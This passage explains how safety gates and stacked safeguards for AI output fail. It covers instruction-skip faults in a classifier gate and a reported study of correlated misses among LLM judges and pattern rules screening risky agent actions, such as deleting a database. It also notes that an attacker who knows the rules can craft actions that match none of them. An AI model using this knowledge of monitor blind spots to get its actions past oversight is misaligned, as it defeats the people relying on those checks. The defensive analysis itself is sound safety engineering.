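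If the classifier times out once in 1,000 replies, a service that fails closed and generates a million replies a day will withhold about 1,000 of them, nearly all harmless. A company may be tempted to go back to the first version during a long outage.

The new version can still fail if the processor skips an instruction. If it skips line 1 and *allowed* is still true from the previous reply, the gate sends a harmful reply despite a correct verdict. Skipping the jump on line 8 has the same effect. An engineer who includes such faults in the fault model can duplicate these steps and run a full campaign on the finished binary, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for the bootloader.

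A harmful reply can still get out if the classifier labels it "harmless", even though every line of the gate works as intended. The engineer has established that no reply goes out without the classifier's approval, but only statistical testing can estimate how often that approval is wrong.

### When stacked safeguards miss the same cases

Adding a second classifier should help with wrong verdicts. The usual calculation multiplies the layers' miss rates (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), but as with the relief valves, this assumes that the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats shared failures as a central problem for AI safety techniques.

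In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often layers miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them versions of Claude and one recorded as GPT-5.5.

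| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as the multiplication predicts. In the beta-factor model used for the relief valves, this corresponds to about 46% of failures having a shared cause.

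Yang also converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If g is the typical miss rate of the layers (their geometric mean), the number is:

equivalent layers = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, it is about 2.1. Choosing a judge from a different company hardly helped. When Yang added a model from DeepSeek, each pairing of it with another judge was equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

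The judges may share a weakness, perhaps from similar training, or some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise. Yang tried to separate these explanations by comparing actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the extra shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it, so it is unclear which explanation matters more. Either way, the second judge adds much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

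The rules did better because they work differently, but they weren't always useful. In one group of actions, mostly involving cloud services, they missed 53% of those they should have blocked. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two are independent.

Improving a layer's own score can also leave the whole stack no safer. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when requests for human review counted as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

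Here too, the miss rate depends on how failure is defined. The judges could answer "review", meaning that a person should decide. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if "review" counts as catching them, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The lower figure is right only if somebody reviews those actions in time.

Yang also found that the company running the judges sometimes used a different model from the one requested. For one judge, this happened in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field naming the model that answered. A customer who reaches a model over the internet can't compute a checksum of its weights, so a safeguard can change after testing without anyone noticing.

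The advantage of mixing rules and judges may not carry over to other settings. On another research team's collection of risky scripts, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Even in the main test, Yang found no clear link between them but could not establish that they were independent. Yang also did not test against an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving the judge as the only safeguard.
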